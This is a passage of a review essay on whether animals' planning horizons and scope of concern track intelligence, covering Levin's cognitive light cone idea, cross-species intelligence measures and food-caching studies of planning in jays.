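# Planning Horizons and Scope of Concern Across Animal Species: Do They Track Intelligence?

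## What is the claim that intelligence grows with the reach of goals?

Animals differ in how soon their actions bring a benefit and in whom those actions help. A tick waits on a grass stem for whatever brushes past. A squirrel buries nuts that it will dig up in winter, and a worker bee feeds larvae that are not its own. People save for retirement and send money to strangers on other continents. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, ask whether such differences correlate with differences in intelligence.

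Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and his co-authors hold that the size of the largest goals an agent can pursue, in space and time, measures its intelligence, whether the agent is a bacterium, a dog, a human or a machine. They add that intelligence and care for others each increase the other. The idea is attractive because it would put every kind of mind on one scale, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the rest.

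### The cognitive light cone

The idea starts from the control loop. A thermostat repeatedly compares a room's temperature with a set point, turning the heating on when there is a gap and off when the gap closes. Living bodies regulate blood sugar, salt and heat in much the same way. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, used "goal" in this engineering sense, to mean a state that a feedback system works to bring about, whether or not anything in the system pictures it. He called the gap between current conditions and the best conditions for life "stress". On his account, minds evolved as these loops extended further in time and space. Memory let an organism anticipate trouble instead of only reacting to it, and cells that joined into networks received information from further away than any one of them could sense.

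Most of the evidence for this claim comes from bodies rather than behaviour. A salamander's tail grafted onto the animal's flank slowly remodels into a limb. The tissue as a whole behaves as if the length of a limb were its set point, although no single cell has that set point. Levin interprets cancer as the same process in reverse. A cell that loses its electrical links with its neighbours stops contributing to the decades-long upkeep of the body and goes back to multiplying for itself, which may kill the body within a year.

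To compare agents, Levin draws a diagram with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space combined on the horizontal axis. The agent sits at the centre, with its memory extending down into the past and its anticipation up into the future. The outline of this shape is the agent's *cognitive light cone*, the boundary of the largest goals it can represent and work towards. The name comes from relativity, where the light cone of an event contains everything that could influence it or that it could influence.

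*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues, added the term "care", defined as concern to relieve stress. It defines intelligence as the degree of an agent's capacity to identify and seek that relief. In the paper's examples, a bacterium can manage the sugar concentration around it, using a little memory and prediction. A dog remembers much more and cares about a wider area, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months' time. Humans can have goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

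The figures for the dog are illustrative. In 2019 Levin had put the limit at several miles or two weeks, and Levin (2022), *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, uses the example of a rat that cannot effectively care about the next town two months from now. None of these papers cites an experiment that shows where the limit falls. Levin seems to have known that the diagrams were sketches, since one of the research projects he proposed in 2019 was to start filling them in with behavioural data from real organisms.

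### What an agent can care about

We can't infer the size of an eagle's goals from how far it can see. Levin's early version of the theory blurred this point because it defined the boundary by the events that an agent can measure and tries to regulate. Doctor and colleagues are more careful. Their boundary encloses an agent's possible goals rather than what it can sense or affect, and they draw two cones to show the difference. The physical cone contains the states the agent could reach from where it is, and the care cone contains the states it cares about. Either cone can extend beyond the other. A chess player who has lost their rooks and queen may still hope to checkmate with them, and so cares about a position that no legal move can reach. Many other positions can be reached by legal moves but lie too deep in the game for the player to consider.

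The cone also represents the largest goals that an agent *could* pursue, whereas an observer sees only the goals that it does pursue. In one of Levin's examples, someone who wants a healthier metabolism locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys somewhere inconvenient, because at midnight they will trade long-term health for a snack. Anyone who watched this person only at midnight would badly underestimate the goals they can plan for.

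The problem is worse with animals, because a species that never prepares for next month may be unable to, or may live where it doesn't need to. An animal that prepares for a distant event shows that it can prepare at least that far ahead, but a failure to prepare shows little unless the test gave the animal a good reason to do so and ruled out simpler explanations, such as not understanding the apparatus.

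### Two slippery words

Some animals fatten every autumn and, if food runs short for a week, eat more afterwards until they are back on course. Such an animal has a *control-loop goal*, which here is a target weight for the time of year that it returns to after a disturbance. The fat will be useful in winter, months later, but the animal need not have any notion of winter, because changing day length may be all that sets the target. A *represented goal* is a future state that the animal itself models and that guides what it does now. If control-loop goals count, the fattening animal's goals reach months ahead, but if only represented goals count, the fattening isn't evidence of how far its goals reach.

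Levin's group has not settled whether an agent must represent its goals. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) hold that a goal exists wherever tools such as control theory help an observer predict what a system will do, even if the system is not aware of having a purpose. Doctor and colleagues write in one place of goals that an agent can represent *and* work towards, and in another of states that it can represent *or* work to change. The difference affects how far an animal's goals reach. Levin credits the cells of a healthy human body with goals that span decades. By the same standard, a dog's tissues have goals that span years, far beyond the two weeks or two months he allows the dog. He can reply that the tissues and the dog are separate agents, one nested inside the other, each with its own cone (he treats insect colonies the same way). That removes the contradiction, but the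 dog's short horizon makes sense only if the slow regulation in its body does not count towards it, which means holding the dog to the stricter standard of represented goals.

The most demanding kind of represented goal involves *mental time travel*, the ability to recall particular past events and imagine particular future ones. Psychologists call the ability to imagine particular future events episodic foresight. A traveller uses it when she pictures tomorrow's freezing station platform and packs a scarf. One can also represent the future without imagining a scene, for example by knowing that a cupboard will have food in it later. Levin's definitions don't rule this out, so an animal without episodic foresight could still have represented goals.

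"Care" is equally ambiguous. Doctor and colleagues use it for any effort towards a preferred state, so a bacterium swimming towards sugar cares about sugar. They also use it for effort on behalf of other agents, which is much closer to what most people mean. Care in the broad sense is bound to grow with the size of an agent's goals, since the two are nearly the same thing. This growth doesn't imply kindness. A cat stalking a bird, for example, attends closely to the bird's state and works hard to change it, but not for the bird's benefit.

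Doctor and colleagues see the difficulty and discuss an extreme version of it. Their model of wide care is the bodhisattva, in Mahāyāna Buddhism a person who vows to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. They contrast the bodhisattva with Māra, a demon of Buddhist scripture who wants no being anywhere to awaken. Māra's concern extends as far as the bodhisattva's and is no more selfish. They answer that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which requires less measuring and modifying than open-ended improvement does. This is not convincing, because a control loop also holds a state steady against disturbance, and the whole theory rests on treating that as work towards a goal. Besides, if the bodhisattva ranks higher because of the variety of changes it seeks, then reach in space and time no longer separates the two.

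The motive for a behaviour can be unclear even when the behaviour plainly benefits another individual. Levin thinks that cells cooperating inside a body are as selfish as before, but that the self they work for has grown. Whether or not this is right about cells, it does not describe an animal that helps a companion who remains a separate individual, which is the case relevant to compassion.

### Four claims in one

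Taken as a definition, the claim is that intelligence is the size of an agent's goals. Doctor and colleagues come close to this when they propose to compare all intelligences directly by the largest scale of their goals. No data can refute a definition, but a definition can be unhelpful, and the bodhisattva vow suggests that this one is. When a person takes the vow, their care cone goes from finite to infinite while their physical cone stays the same. Doctor and colleagues accept that the person's mind will carry on in many ways as before, but conclude that infinite concern brings an immediate link to infinite intelligence. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as what a person can learn, remember or work out will object, because the vow has so far changed only what the person aims at.

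Levin and his co-authors also define intelligence in other ways. Levin and Resnik follow the psychologist William James and define it as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. Levin has also measured it by how well an agent avoids getting stuck at a point where every small step looks like a loss, as a dog does when it walks away from food behind a fence to get around the fence. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure it by how much more efficiently an agent searches than a random walk would. None of these measures includes the size or distance of the goal. An octopus that finds three ways into a jar is flexible, but its goal is a meal a few inches away. Flexibility and reach therefore have to be measured separately to find out whether they go together.

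One factual claim is that species that score higher on tests of intelligence should also have goals further in the future. Pezzulo and Levin restate this cautiously in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (February 2026), where a more extended cone goes with a greater ability to solve hard problems flexibly "as a first approximation". They now give the cone many dimensions, including spatial range, depth in time, the complexity of goals, the variety of means available and the "radius of care", meaning the other entities whose states the agent takes into account. These dimensions need not vary together. In their example, a honeybee may navigate towards goals over a fairly large area but have little depth in time. They also grant that narrowing one's scope can be the intelligent response to a change in circumstances.

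All of this is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test. One clever species with a short planning horizon is now only weak evidence against it, and only a pattern across many species could settle the matter. The claim may also be partly circular. If the cone includes the variety of available means, and intelligence is the ability to reach goals by various means, then some of the correlation follows from the definitions. The dog at the fence raises the same concern, because being willing to take the long way round already involves a little foresight. A fair test needs a measure of intelligence that involves no waiting or planning. The claim gains support if scores on that measure predict how far ahead species prepare, even after controlling for similarities due to common descent. Finding no such relation in a decent sample, or finding that planning horizons follow diet and season instead,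 would weaken it.

The claim about other individuals needs its own evidence, because it could be true or false whatever the answer about time. An animal might, for example, plan months ahead entirely for its own benefit. Doctor and colleagues describe intelligence and compassion as tightly linked, which suggests that more intelligent species should spend effort on others besides offspring and kin, including unrelated companions and perhaps strangers. Finding this pattern beyond what kinship and group living would predict would support their view. Evidence that the most generous species are only average problem-solvers, or that the most intelligent ones ignore strangers in need, would count against it.

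Doctor and colleagues also write that by including others' stress among its primary goals, an individual "necessarily" enlarges its cognitive boundary and increases its intelligence. They suggest this happens because control loops are modular, so sensors that normally face inward need only turn outward to take in the states of others. Recognising other agents then leads to more care, which in turn improves recognition, both over evolution and within a single life. On these grounds they offer the bodhisattva vow as a design principle for artificial intelligence.

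"Necessarily" is a very strong word here. An agent that adds another's troubles to its own gains goals, but if the other is a hungry chick in the same nest, those goals extend barely any further in space or time. A wider boundary guarantees greater intelligence only if the two are the same by definition. On any other measure, the link needs evidence. A correlation between species would not be enough, because intelligence might make wide concern possible, or long lives and group living might favour both. Better evidence would be lineages that began to help others and only later became better at solving problems, or individuals whose test scores rise after they start caring for another. Clear cases in which concern widened but problem-solving did not improve would show that the link is not a necessary one, though there might still be a weaker tendency.

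*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) describes a computer model of a related idea. Scrambled cells on a grid had to rearrange themselves into a picture of a smiling face. A cell in the wrong place counted as stressed and tried to move, while cells already in the right place stayed put and blocked its path. In one version, a blocked cell could pass its stress to its neighbours, which then opened a channel for it. Populations with this ability reached the target faster. But the neighbours were programmed to make way, and it was the collective's performance that improved. No cell adopted another's welfare as a goal; as Shreesha and Levin point out, each was only reducing its own stress. So the model shows that sharing stress can help a group solve a problem, but not whether an animal that cares about others gets better at solving problems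 itself.

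## How can the intelligence of different species be compared?

Comparative psychologists can measure intelligence separately from how far ahead an animal plans in two ways. They can give many species the same problems, or count how often each species does something clever in the wild, and see whether some species consistently do well. Or they can use the brain's size or number of nerve cells as a proxy for intelligence. Brains are much easier to measure than behaviour, but these measurements are only useful if they predict behaviour.

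### One score for many tasks

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *general intelligence*, or g. The same statistics can be applied to a table with a row for each species and a column for each task. If species that rank high on one task also tend to rank high on the others, a single number per species reproduces most of the table. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call this number G to distinguish it from g, which describes differences between individuals of one species.

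In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published laboratory experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, covering nine kinds of problem. In one, the animal had to work out which of several strings was tied to food. In another, called reversal learning, the animal learned which of two objects earned a reward, and then the experimenter switched them. As Burkart and colleagues report, one score per group predicted 85% of the rankings correctly, and the great apes outperformed every other genus. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) instead collected reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extractive foraging (getting at food hidden inside things like shells or bark). Across 62 primate species, one factor accounted for 65% of the variation.

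The scores from laboratory tests and field reports also agreed with each other. I find this more persuasive than either percentage, because the two methods are prone to different errors. The percentages depend on which species are in the sample, and a mixture of apes and lemurs will always look more orderly than twenty kinds of macaque.

*A Modular Mind?*, however, found no common factor in individual data from 99 animals of seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that four of the seven species were great apes, which differ little in G. That seems fair, but it also means that G is more useful for distinguishing apes from lemurs than for ranking a gorilla against a chimpanzee.

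Researchers disagree about what G consists of. Franck Ramus, in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, points out that the same genes and cell properties influence many parts of the brain, so even the abilities of a mind made entirely of specialised modules would tend to improve or decline together. He may be right, but testing Levin's claim requires only a score that ranks species, whatever produces it.

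David Shuker and co-authors raise further problems in the same set of commentaries. Good stereo vision and nimble hands help with many tasks. Observers see more of every behaviour, clever or not, in a large group. Some habits also occur together: leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, range less widely and use tools less than omnivores do. Such associations could produce a false positive in a test of Levin's claim. Scattered, seasonal food might favour both ingenuity and preparation for later, without either depending on the other, so any comparison has to take diet into account.

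G also partly reflects self-control. Deaner's nine problems included detours around barriers and a task in which the animal had to remember for a while where food was. Reversal learning, which had the closest link to G, requires an animal to drop a habit that has been rewarded. Burkart and colleagues find that G accounts for about two thirds of the variation in a separate self-control score, but some of that relation may arise because the problems used to measure G also require self-control. This overlap is less of a concern for planning over days or months, which none of the nine problems required.

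### Brain size and neuron counts

Deaner and colleagues then asked which brain measure best predicts G in primates. The news release *Bigger is smarter* (2007) reports that overall brain size, uncorrected for body size, was the best predictor.

Larger bodies need more brain just to run them, so brain size has to be corrected for body size. A plain ratio of brain to body mass doesn't work, since a shrew's brain is 10% of its body mass and a man's is under 2%, according to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*. The usual correction is Harry Jerison's encephalisation quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. In grams, the expected mass is 0.12 times body mass to the power of two thirds. But capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral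 System and Its Link to Cognition* notes. EQ can also change when only the body has changed. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that brain size in carnivores lags behind body size over evolutionary time, so a lineage that had recently shrunk would have an inflated EQ for a while.

Deaner told his employer, Grand Valley State University, that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary because otherwise men should have higher IQs than women, and elephants and whales should be smarter than people. *A farewell to EQ* proposes estimating the correction from primates whose males and females differ greatly in size but presumably not in intelligence. The difference between their brains shows how much extra brain a bigger body needs. This gives an exponent of about 0.27, far below Jerison's two thirds, and the resulting measure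 fits primate test results better than EQ does.

Brains also differ in cell density. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Olkowicz and colleagues applied this method to birds in 2016. *Bird brains* summarises their finding that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. The most relevant part of the forebrain here is the pallium, which includes the cortex in mammals. A survey cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition* found that bird species with more neurons in the pallium innovate more. But innovation also rose with absolute and relative brain size, so even among birds, neuron counts aren't obviously a better guide than brain size.

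The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two species. The table uses rounded figures from Olkowicz's team for the raven and from Herculano-Houzel's team for the capuchin and the elephant.

| | Raven | Capuchin | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 1.2 kg | 3.3 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Brain mass | 14 g | 52 g | 4,600 g |
| Brain as share of body | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.09% |
| EQ | about 1 | about 2 | 1.3 |
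| Neurons in whole brain | 2.2 billion | 3.7 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in pallium or cortex | 1.2 billion | 1.1 billion | 5.6 billion |

The ranking depends on the measure. The elephant has by far the heaviest brain and the raven the lightest. The capuchin has the highest EQ, but if we replace Jerison's exponent with 0.27, the elephant ranks first, with a score about twelve times the capuchin's. That exponent comes from primates, however, and may not apply to elephants. The raven has slightly more forebrain neurons than the capuchin, though its brain weighs about a quarter as much. The elephant has an enormous number of neurons, but most are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

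Deaner's and Reader's G scores cover only primates, so they can't show whether brain mass is a good measure across distant groups. The limited evidence from behaviour counts against it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar performance in the two groups, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than twenty times as heavy as a raven's. Brain volume is a reasonable stand-in for G within primates, but a poor one for comparing a bird with a mammal.

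### Why related species are not separate evidence

Suppose we have a good measure of intelligence and want to know whether it predicts how far ahead species plan. Here are four invented species from two families.

| Species | Family | Test score | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | 2 days |
| B | first | 2 | 1 day |
| C | second | 8 | 9 days |
| D | second | 9 | 8 days |

An ordinary regression treats the four species as independent points. The correlation is 0.96, and each extra point of score is associated with almost one extra day of planning. But within each family, the higher-scoring species has the shorter planning horizon. The whole trend comes from one difference between the two families, which may have arisen only once, between their ancestors, for many possible reasons.

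*Phylogenetic regression* allows for this. One version, which Joseph Felsenstein published in 1985, replaces the species with the differences between them:

1. Compare the closest relatives. B scores one point more than A and plans one day less, and the same is true of D and C. Each difference arose after its pair split, so the two are independent.
2. Average each pair to estimate its ancestor. The ancestors differ by seven points and seven days.
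3. Scale each difference by the time it had to build up. If traits drift at random, the typical gap grows with the square root of time. Say each pair split one million years ago and the families split ten million years ago. Each pair then has two million years of separate evolution (one on each branch), so we divide its differences by √2, and 1 becomes 0.7. The ancestors have eighteen million years between them, plus one million to allow for having estimated them, so we divide by √19, and 7 becomes 1.6.
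4. Fit a line through zero to the three scaled differences. It has to pass through zero because it makes no difference which species we subtract from which.

The correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.44, which is too weak to rely on with only three differences. If B and D had also planned further ahead than A and C, the correlation would have stayed high.

The same reasoning applies to a dozen species. If six of them inherited large brains and long horizons from one ancestor, counting them as six confirmations counts one event six times. Each species adds only what has changed since it split from its relatives, and that change is often small enough for testing errors to hide it. For example, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that three genera supply 96% of the recorded cases of primate tool use: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and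 capuchins. The first two genera are both great apes, so tool use may have only two independent origins among the three. Reader's team did run phylogenetic analyses on their data, which is one reason to take their G seriously.

### Doing better than chance

The comparison with a random walk that Chis-Ciure and Levin propose needs neither a brain nor a battery of tests. Their score, K, is a logarithm:

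K = log₁₀ (cost of random search ÷ cost to the agent)

A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means it does ten times better. Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba crawling towards food about a tenth of a millimetre away. It would take roughly 17,500 seconds to reach the food by wandering at random, but it takes about 100 by following a chemical gradient. The ratio is 175, so K is about 2.2. They estimate that the amoeba looks ahead by about a third of a second.

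So an agent can score well with a goal that is close in both space and time. A person who knows the code to a six-digit padlock scores even higher. Opening it takes them one try, while random guessing would take a million on average, so K is 6 even though the goal is only a few seconds away.

A fair test requires a measure that is independent of the size of the goal, but K is only partly so. The time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance, while the time a direct route takes grows in proportion to the distance. If the amoeba's food were ten times further away and it crawled there just as directly, its K would rise by one point even though it was no more intelligent. A comparison of species on K would therefore have to give them all goals of the same size.

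K also depends heavily on what counts as random. Chis-Ciure and Levin's second example is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in barium chloride and which, over 37 days, grows a new head that tolerates it. About 2,700 genes change their activity. Assuming that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes, they calculate a K of about 21. If five genes were enough, the same arithmetic would give about 9. Nobody knows how many genes the worm needed, and Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its random baseline. K could be useful for comparing animals that solve the same well-defined puzzle, but its values for a flatworm and a monkey aren't comparable in a way that helps here.

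### Is there one scale at all?

Some philosophers think trying to compare the intelligence of different species is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) focus on AI but also draw on animals. They consider an agent intelligent to the extent that it can use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Because there are countless goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, they argue that any overall score is arbitrary and that an equally plausible formula would produce a very different score.

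The findings on G partly resolve the problem of how to weight different tasks, because weights make a big difference only when species rank differently on different tasks. If species that do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, most sensible weightings will put them in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this reasoning, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. But they also say that skills correlate poorly between species, which looks wrong for primates.

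It may well be right about animals in general. In both primate data sets, G leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained, and the tasks are ones that people regard as clever and primates can attempt. Neither set tests echolocation or navigation across an ocean. Arden and Zietsch remark in their commentary on Burkart and colleagues that a smart elephant makes a lousy bat. Another commentator, Robert Sternberg, gives an example of how easily a test can miss an ability even in people. Kpelle villagers in West Africa sorted objects by use rather than by category, which the testers took for a lack of ability. When asked to sort as a stupid person would, the villagers sorted by category without trouble, but testers can't give a raven or an elephant that instruction.

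The claim about planning can therefore be tested among primates, where G gives a usable ranking, and perhaps among birds, where innovation, tool use and learning are also correlated across species. We can compare particular abilities in a raven and an elephant, but we can't yet say which animal is more intelligent. Levin's scale is meant to run from bacteria to humans, and we have no independent measure of intelligence to check it against over most of that range.

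## Do food-storing birds plan for future needs?

A Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crows that lives mainly on pine seeds, may hide a seed in October and dig it up as much as nine months later. Chickadees also store seeds, mostly for days or weeks. Young squirrels bury nuts in their first autumn, before they have lived through a winter. If the time between storing and eating measured how far ahead an animal plans, the nutcracker would plan well beyond the two weeks or two months that Levin attributes to a dog.

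Storing food doesn't by itself show that an animal is planning for the future. The squirrels bury nuts even though they can't remember a winter, so an inherited urge must account for most of this behavior. Jays have such an urge as well. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that scrub-jays with no suitable food to hide will hide stones. Present appetite also affects what jays store, since a jay that has just eaten its fill of peanuts hides fewer peanuts. Together, the urge and the appetite could lead a jay to store enough food for winter without having any notion of winter. To find out whether a bird represents the future, experimenters have to change what will happen later and see whether the bird stores differently.

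Tests of planning also have to rule out present needs. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which holds that only humans can act now for a need they don't yet feel. A dog waiting by its bowl is not a counterexample if it is already hungry. A person who shops for tomorrow's dinner straight after a large lunch is acting for a future need, and an animal that did the equivalent would be a counterexample.

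In 2006 Naqshbandi and Roberts tested the hypothesis with thirst. Squirrel monkeys and rats chose between a small and a large helping of food that would make them thirsty, and they got water back sooner if they took the small one. The monkeys switched to the small helping, although they were not yet thirsty when they chose. The rats did not, and neither did rhesus macaques in a later version of the test. But the monkeys faced the same choice many times, so they may simply have learned which helping turned out less unpleasant. Studies of birds often have the same problem.

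### Remembering what, where and when

In people, remembering particular events and imagining future ones seem to depend on the same parts of the brain. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can conduct a choir, but he forgets what happened seconds ago and can't imagine his own future. A bird that could remember particular events might therefore be able to plan.

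Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson looked for such memories in 1998. Their scrub-jays hid peanuts in one tray and waxworms, which they prefer, in another. The birds stored the second food 120 hours after the first and got both trays back four hours later, so the worms were either 4 or 124 hours old, depending on which food was stored first. Some of the birds had learned in training that worms rot over the longer period. In the test, the experimenters emptied the trays so that smell could not guide the search. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports that the birds that had learned about rotting searched for worms when the worms were 4 hours old and for peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old. Birds that had never found rotten worms did not switch.

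Clayton and Dickinson called this *episodic-like memory*, meaning memory of what happened, where and how long ago, with no claim that the bird relives the event. A later experiment showed that jays can use this memory flexibly. They hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On days four and five, they found that the crickets in the first two trays had gone bad after three days, although crickets of that age had always been fresh before. On day six, they searched less for the crickets in the third tray. They had hidden those crickets before learning that crickets could spoil that quickly, so they must have combined an old memory with new information.

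Zentall objects that a bird can know such things without remembering the event, just as he knows what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without having been there. A jay might likewise keep track of its current stores without remembering hiding the food.

Other critics suspected that the jays in the original experiment had only forgotten where the worms were. With two trays, a bird that gives up on one has to search the other. Worsfold and colleagues therefore added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. Only four of their 11 scrub-jays finished the experiment. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worm tray, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, when the worms should have rotted, one of the four went first to the tray of pine nuts, as expected by chance. Over the whole session, the birds searched the nut tray most and the unused trays least, which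 isn't what complete forgetting predicts. However, four birds are too few to make any of these results firm.

This kind of memory doesn't obviously track intelligence. Davies and Clayton list rats, dogs and cuttlefish among the animals with some evidence for it, while *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports a failure in a species that scores near the top on most other problems. It also isn't planning, since a jay that chooses between two trays is using the past to decide where to look now.

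### Tomorrow's breakfast

The best-known test of planning in birds came from Clayton's laboratory in 2007. Raby and colleagues tested eight scrub-jays, according to Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead*. For six days, each bird alternated between two rooms, spending each morning in one of them. One room always had breakfast, and the other had no food for the first two hours. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, they were given nuts they could hide and access to both rooms, both for the first time. They put most of the nuts in the room without breakfast.

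In a second experiment, the birds always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they hid more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. Sara Shettleworth, a leading researcher on animal cognition, told Science News Explores in *A meal plan for birds* that these were the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning. A great strength of the tests is that the birds had never before stored or recovered food in those rooms, so no reward could have taught them where to put it.

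It was less clear whether the birds were acting against their present appetite, so Correia and colleagues tested this in another experiment published that year. They let scrub-jays eat their fill of one food before storing and of another before recovery. A bird full of peanuts would want kibble when storing, but it would want peanuts later, after a meal of kibble. According to Thom and Clayton's summary in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014), the birds stored less of the food they had just eaten on the first trial, as present appetite would dictate. On the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. In 2012 Cheke and Clayton found that four Eurasian jays could also store food against their current desires, for two separate recoveries at which they would want different foods.

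### Two simpler explanations

The birds in Correia's experiment changed their behaviour only after they had recovered food once. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports an objection from Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who had argued that only humans travel mentally in time. They objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This seems unfair if it refers to the first trial, because the birds could not yet know what they would eat before recovery, so even a perfect planner would have got that trial wrong. The later trials are a problem because by the time the birds had the information they needed to plan, they had also had a chance to learn from the result.

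*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes how such learning could work. A jay digs up a food that it wants and remembers having put it there. The pleasure of finding the food strengthens the habit of storing that food in that place, so the bird does the same next time without needing to think ahead. This explains both satiety studies and an experiment by de Kort and colleagues, in which the experimenters moved four birds' worms from tray A to tray B before recovery. After two rounds of this, those birds preferred to store in B. But learning at recovery can't explain the breakfast study, because those birds had recovered nothing.

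Shettleworth herself proposed the second explanation, *compensatory caching*. Jays may tend to store each kind of food where they haven't found it before. This would be sensible, since a thief that finds one patch then gets only part of the supply. Wild American crows, for example, carry walnuts up to two kilometres before hiding them, and observers never saw them store nuts near the fruiting trees. A jay with this tendency would put nuts in the room without breakfast, and would store peanuts and kibble each in the room where the other had been served. Raby's birds did both, and this tendency would produce the same behaviour without any planning for the morning. However, it does not explain the satiety studies, where the birds' choices depended on their appetite at recovery. De Kort's birds also did the opposite, storing more in the tray where they had found food.

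Neither learning from rewards nor a habit of scattering food explains all the studies alone, but together they do. Both mechanisms are plausible, since many kinds of animals learn from rewards and we would expect a bird that lives off its stores to have a habit of scattering food. Planning explains all the studies by itself, but the plausibility of the two mechanisms makes this a weaker reason to prefer it.

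In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) used simulated birds to test how much food-storing behaviour simple learning can explain. The birds had appetites for particular foods, a memory of what they had stored where and how long ago, and adjustable tendencies to store each food in each place. These tendencies strengthened or weakened depending on whether the bird's later recovery of the food was good or bad. The tendency to store a food in a place also rose slowly while the bird was hungry for that food there, which is enough to reproduce the breakfast result without the bird simulating any future event. Brea and colleagues ran the birds through 28 published experiments and found that this model fitted the data as well as a second one, in which birds replayed past sequences of events before deciding what to store.

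The model shows that the existing experiments can't distinguish a bird that plans from one that has learned useful habits. It doesn't show that real jays lack foresight. Brea and colleagues tuned it separately to each experiment because no single group of settings captured the large differences between experiments. Even then, when the simulations used as few birds as the original experiments, only about half of the runs reproduced the main statistical results. With ten times as many birds, the figure rose to 85–90%. Clayton, whose laboratory produced most of the evidence for planning, co-wrote the paper.

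### A test that sets the accounts against each other

Amodio and colleagues, again including Clayton, designed an experiment in which a planner and a compensating bird should do opposite things. For nine days, Eurasian jays visited one of three rooms each day in a fixed rotation, while food came and went on a two-day cycle. For half of the birds in the simpler version of the experiment, the schedule looked like this:

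| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | food | none | food |
| Days 4–6 | none | food | none |
| Days 7–9 | food | none | food |
| Expected on days 10–12 | none | food | none |

A few hours after the last visit, the bird could store food in all three rooms. Room B had provided food least often, so a compensating bird should store the most there. But a bird that had worked out the pattern would expect food in B on its next visit and none in A or C. It should store food in A for the next day, and perhaps in C as well, but not in B. In the other version, every room had food every day, but the type alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts.

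Nine jays took part, and six completed each version. Amodio and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a statistical model that set limits on how often a bird should store food in each room. They added simpler models, such as one in which the room makes no difference, and calculated how probable each model was given the birds' choices. These probabilities add up to 1 across all the models.

In the version with two foods, the best model, at 0.997, was one in which each bird had its own favourite food and stored it at the same rate in every room. The best planning model received 0.0014 and the best compensating model 0.00001. One jay stored food as a planner would, but another hid a single item and a third hid nothing. In the simpler version, a model with equal storing in all three rooms received 0.72, compensation 0.16 and planning 0.002. A jay called Caracas hid eight, seven and seven items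 in the three rooms, and one called Quito hid nine, eight and eight. A bird that compensated for past shortages would have favoured one room over the others, so this even storing does not support a rule of spreading food out, though it may seem to.

This test was hard because a jay had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one to predict its next visit, having seen each room only three times for 15 minutes. Raby's scrub-jays had two-hour mornings in rooms that never changed. Amodio and colleagues also note that a single test trial per bird could have missed all but a very large effect. The result therefore doesn't refute the breakfast study, which used another species and an easier problem, but it doesn't support either explanation of that study.

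The closest replication of the scrub-jay experiment used the same procedure with Canada jays and found the opposite preference. These birds stored their food in the place where food was usually available. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few. That is possible, but a small sample more easily explains finding no preference than finding a reversed one.

The Canada jay is an informative case because it depends so heavily on stored food. *Fecal DNA metabarcoding helps characterize the Canada jay's diet* uses stomach contents and droppings to estimate that 39% of the food items adults ate in winter had probably been stored, and only 6% were probably fresh. Evidently, a bird can store food for a northern winter and still fail a test of planning for the next morning.

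### How far ahead do the birds look?

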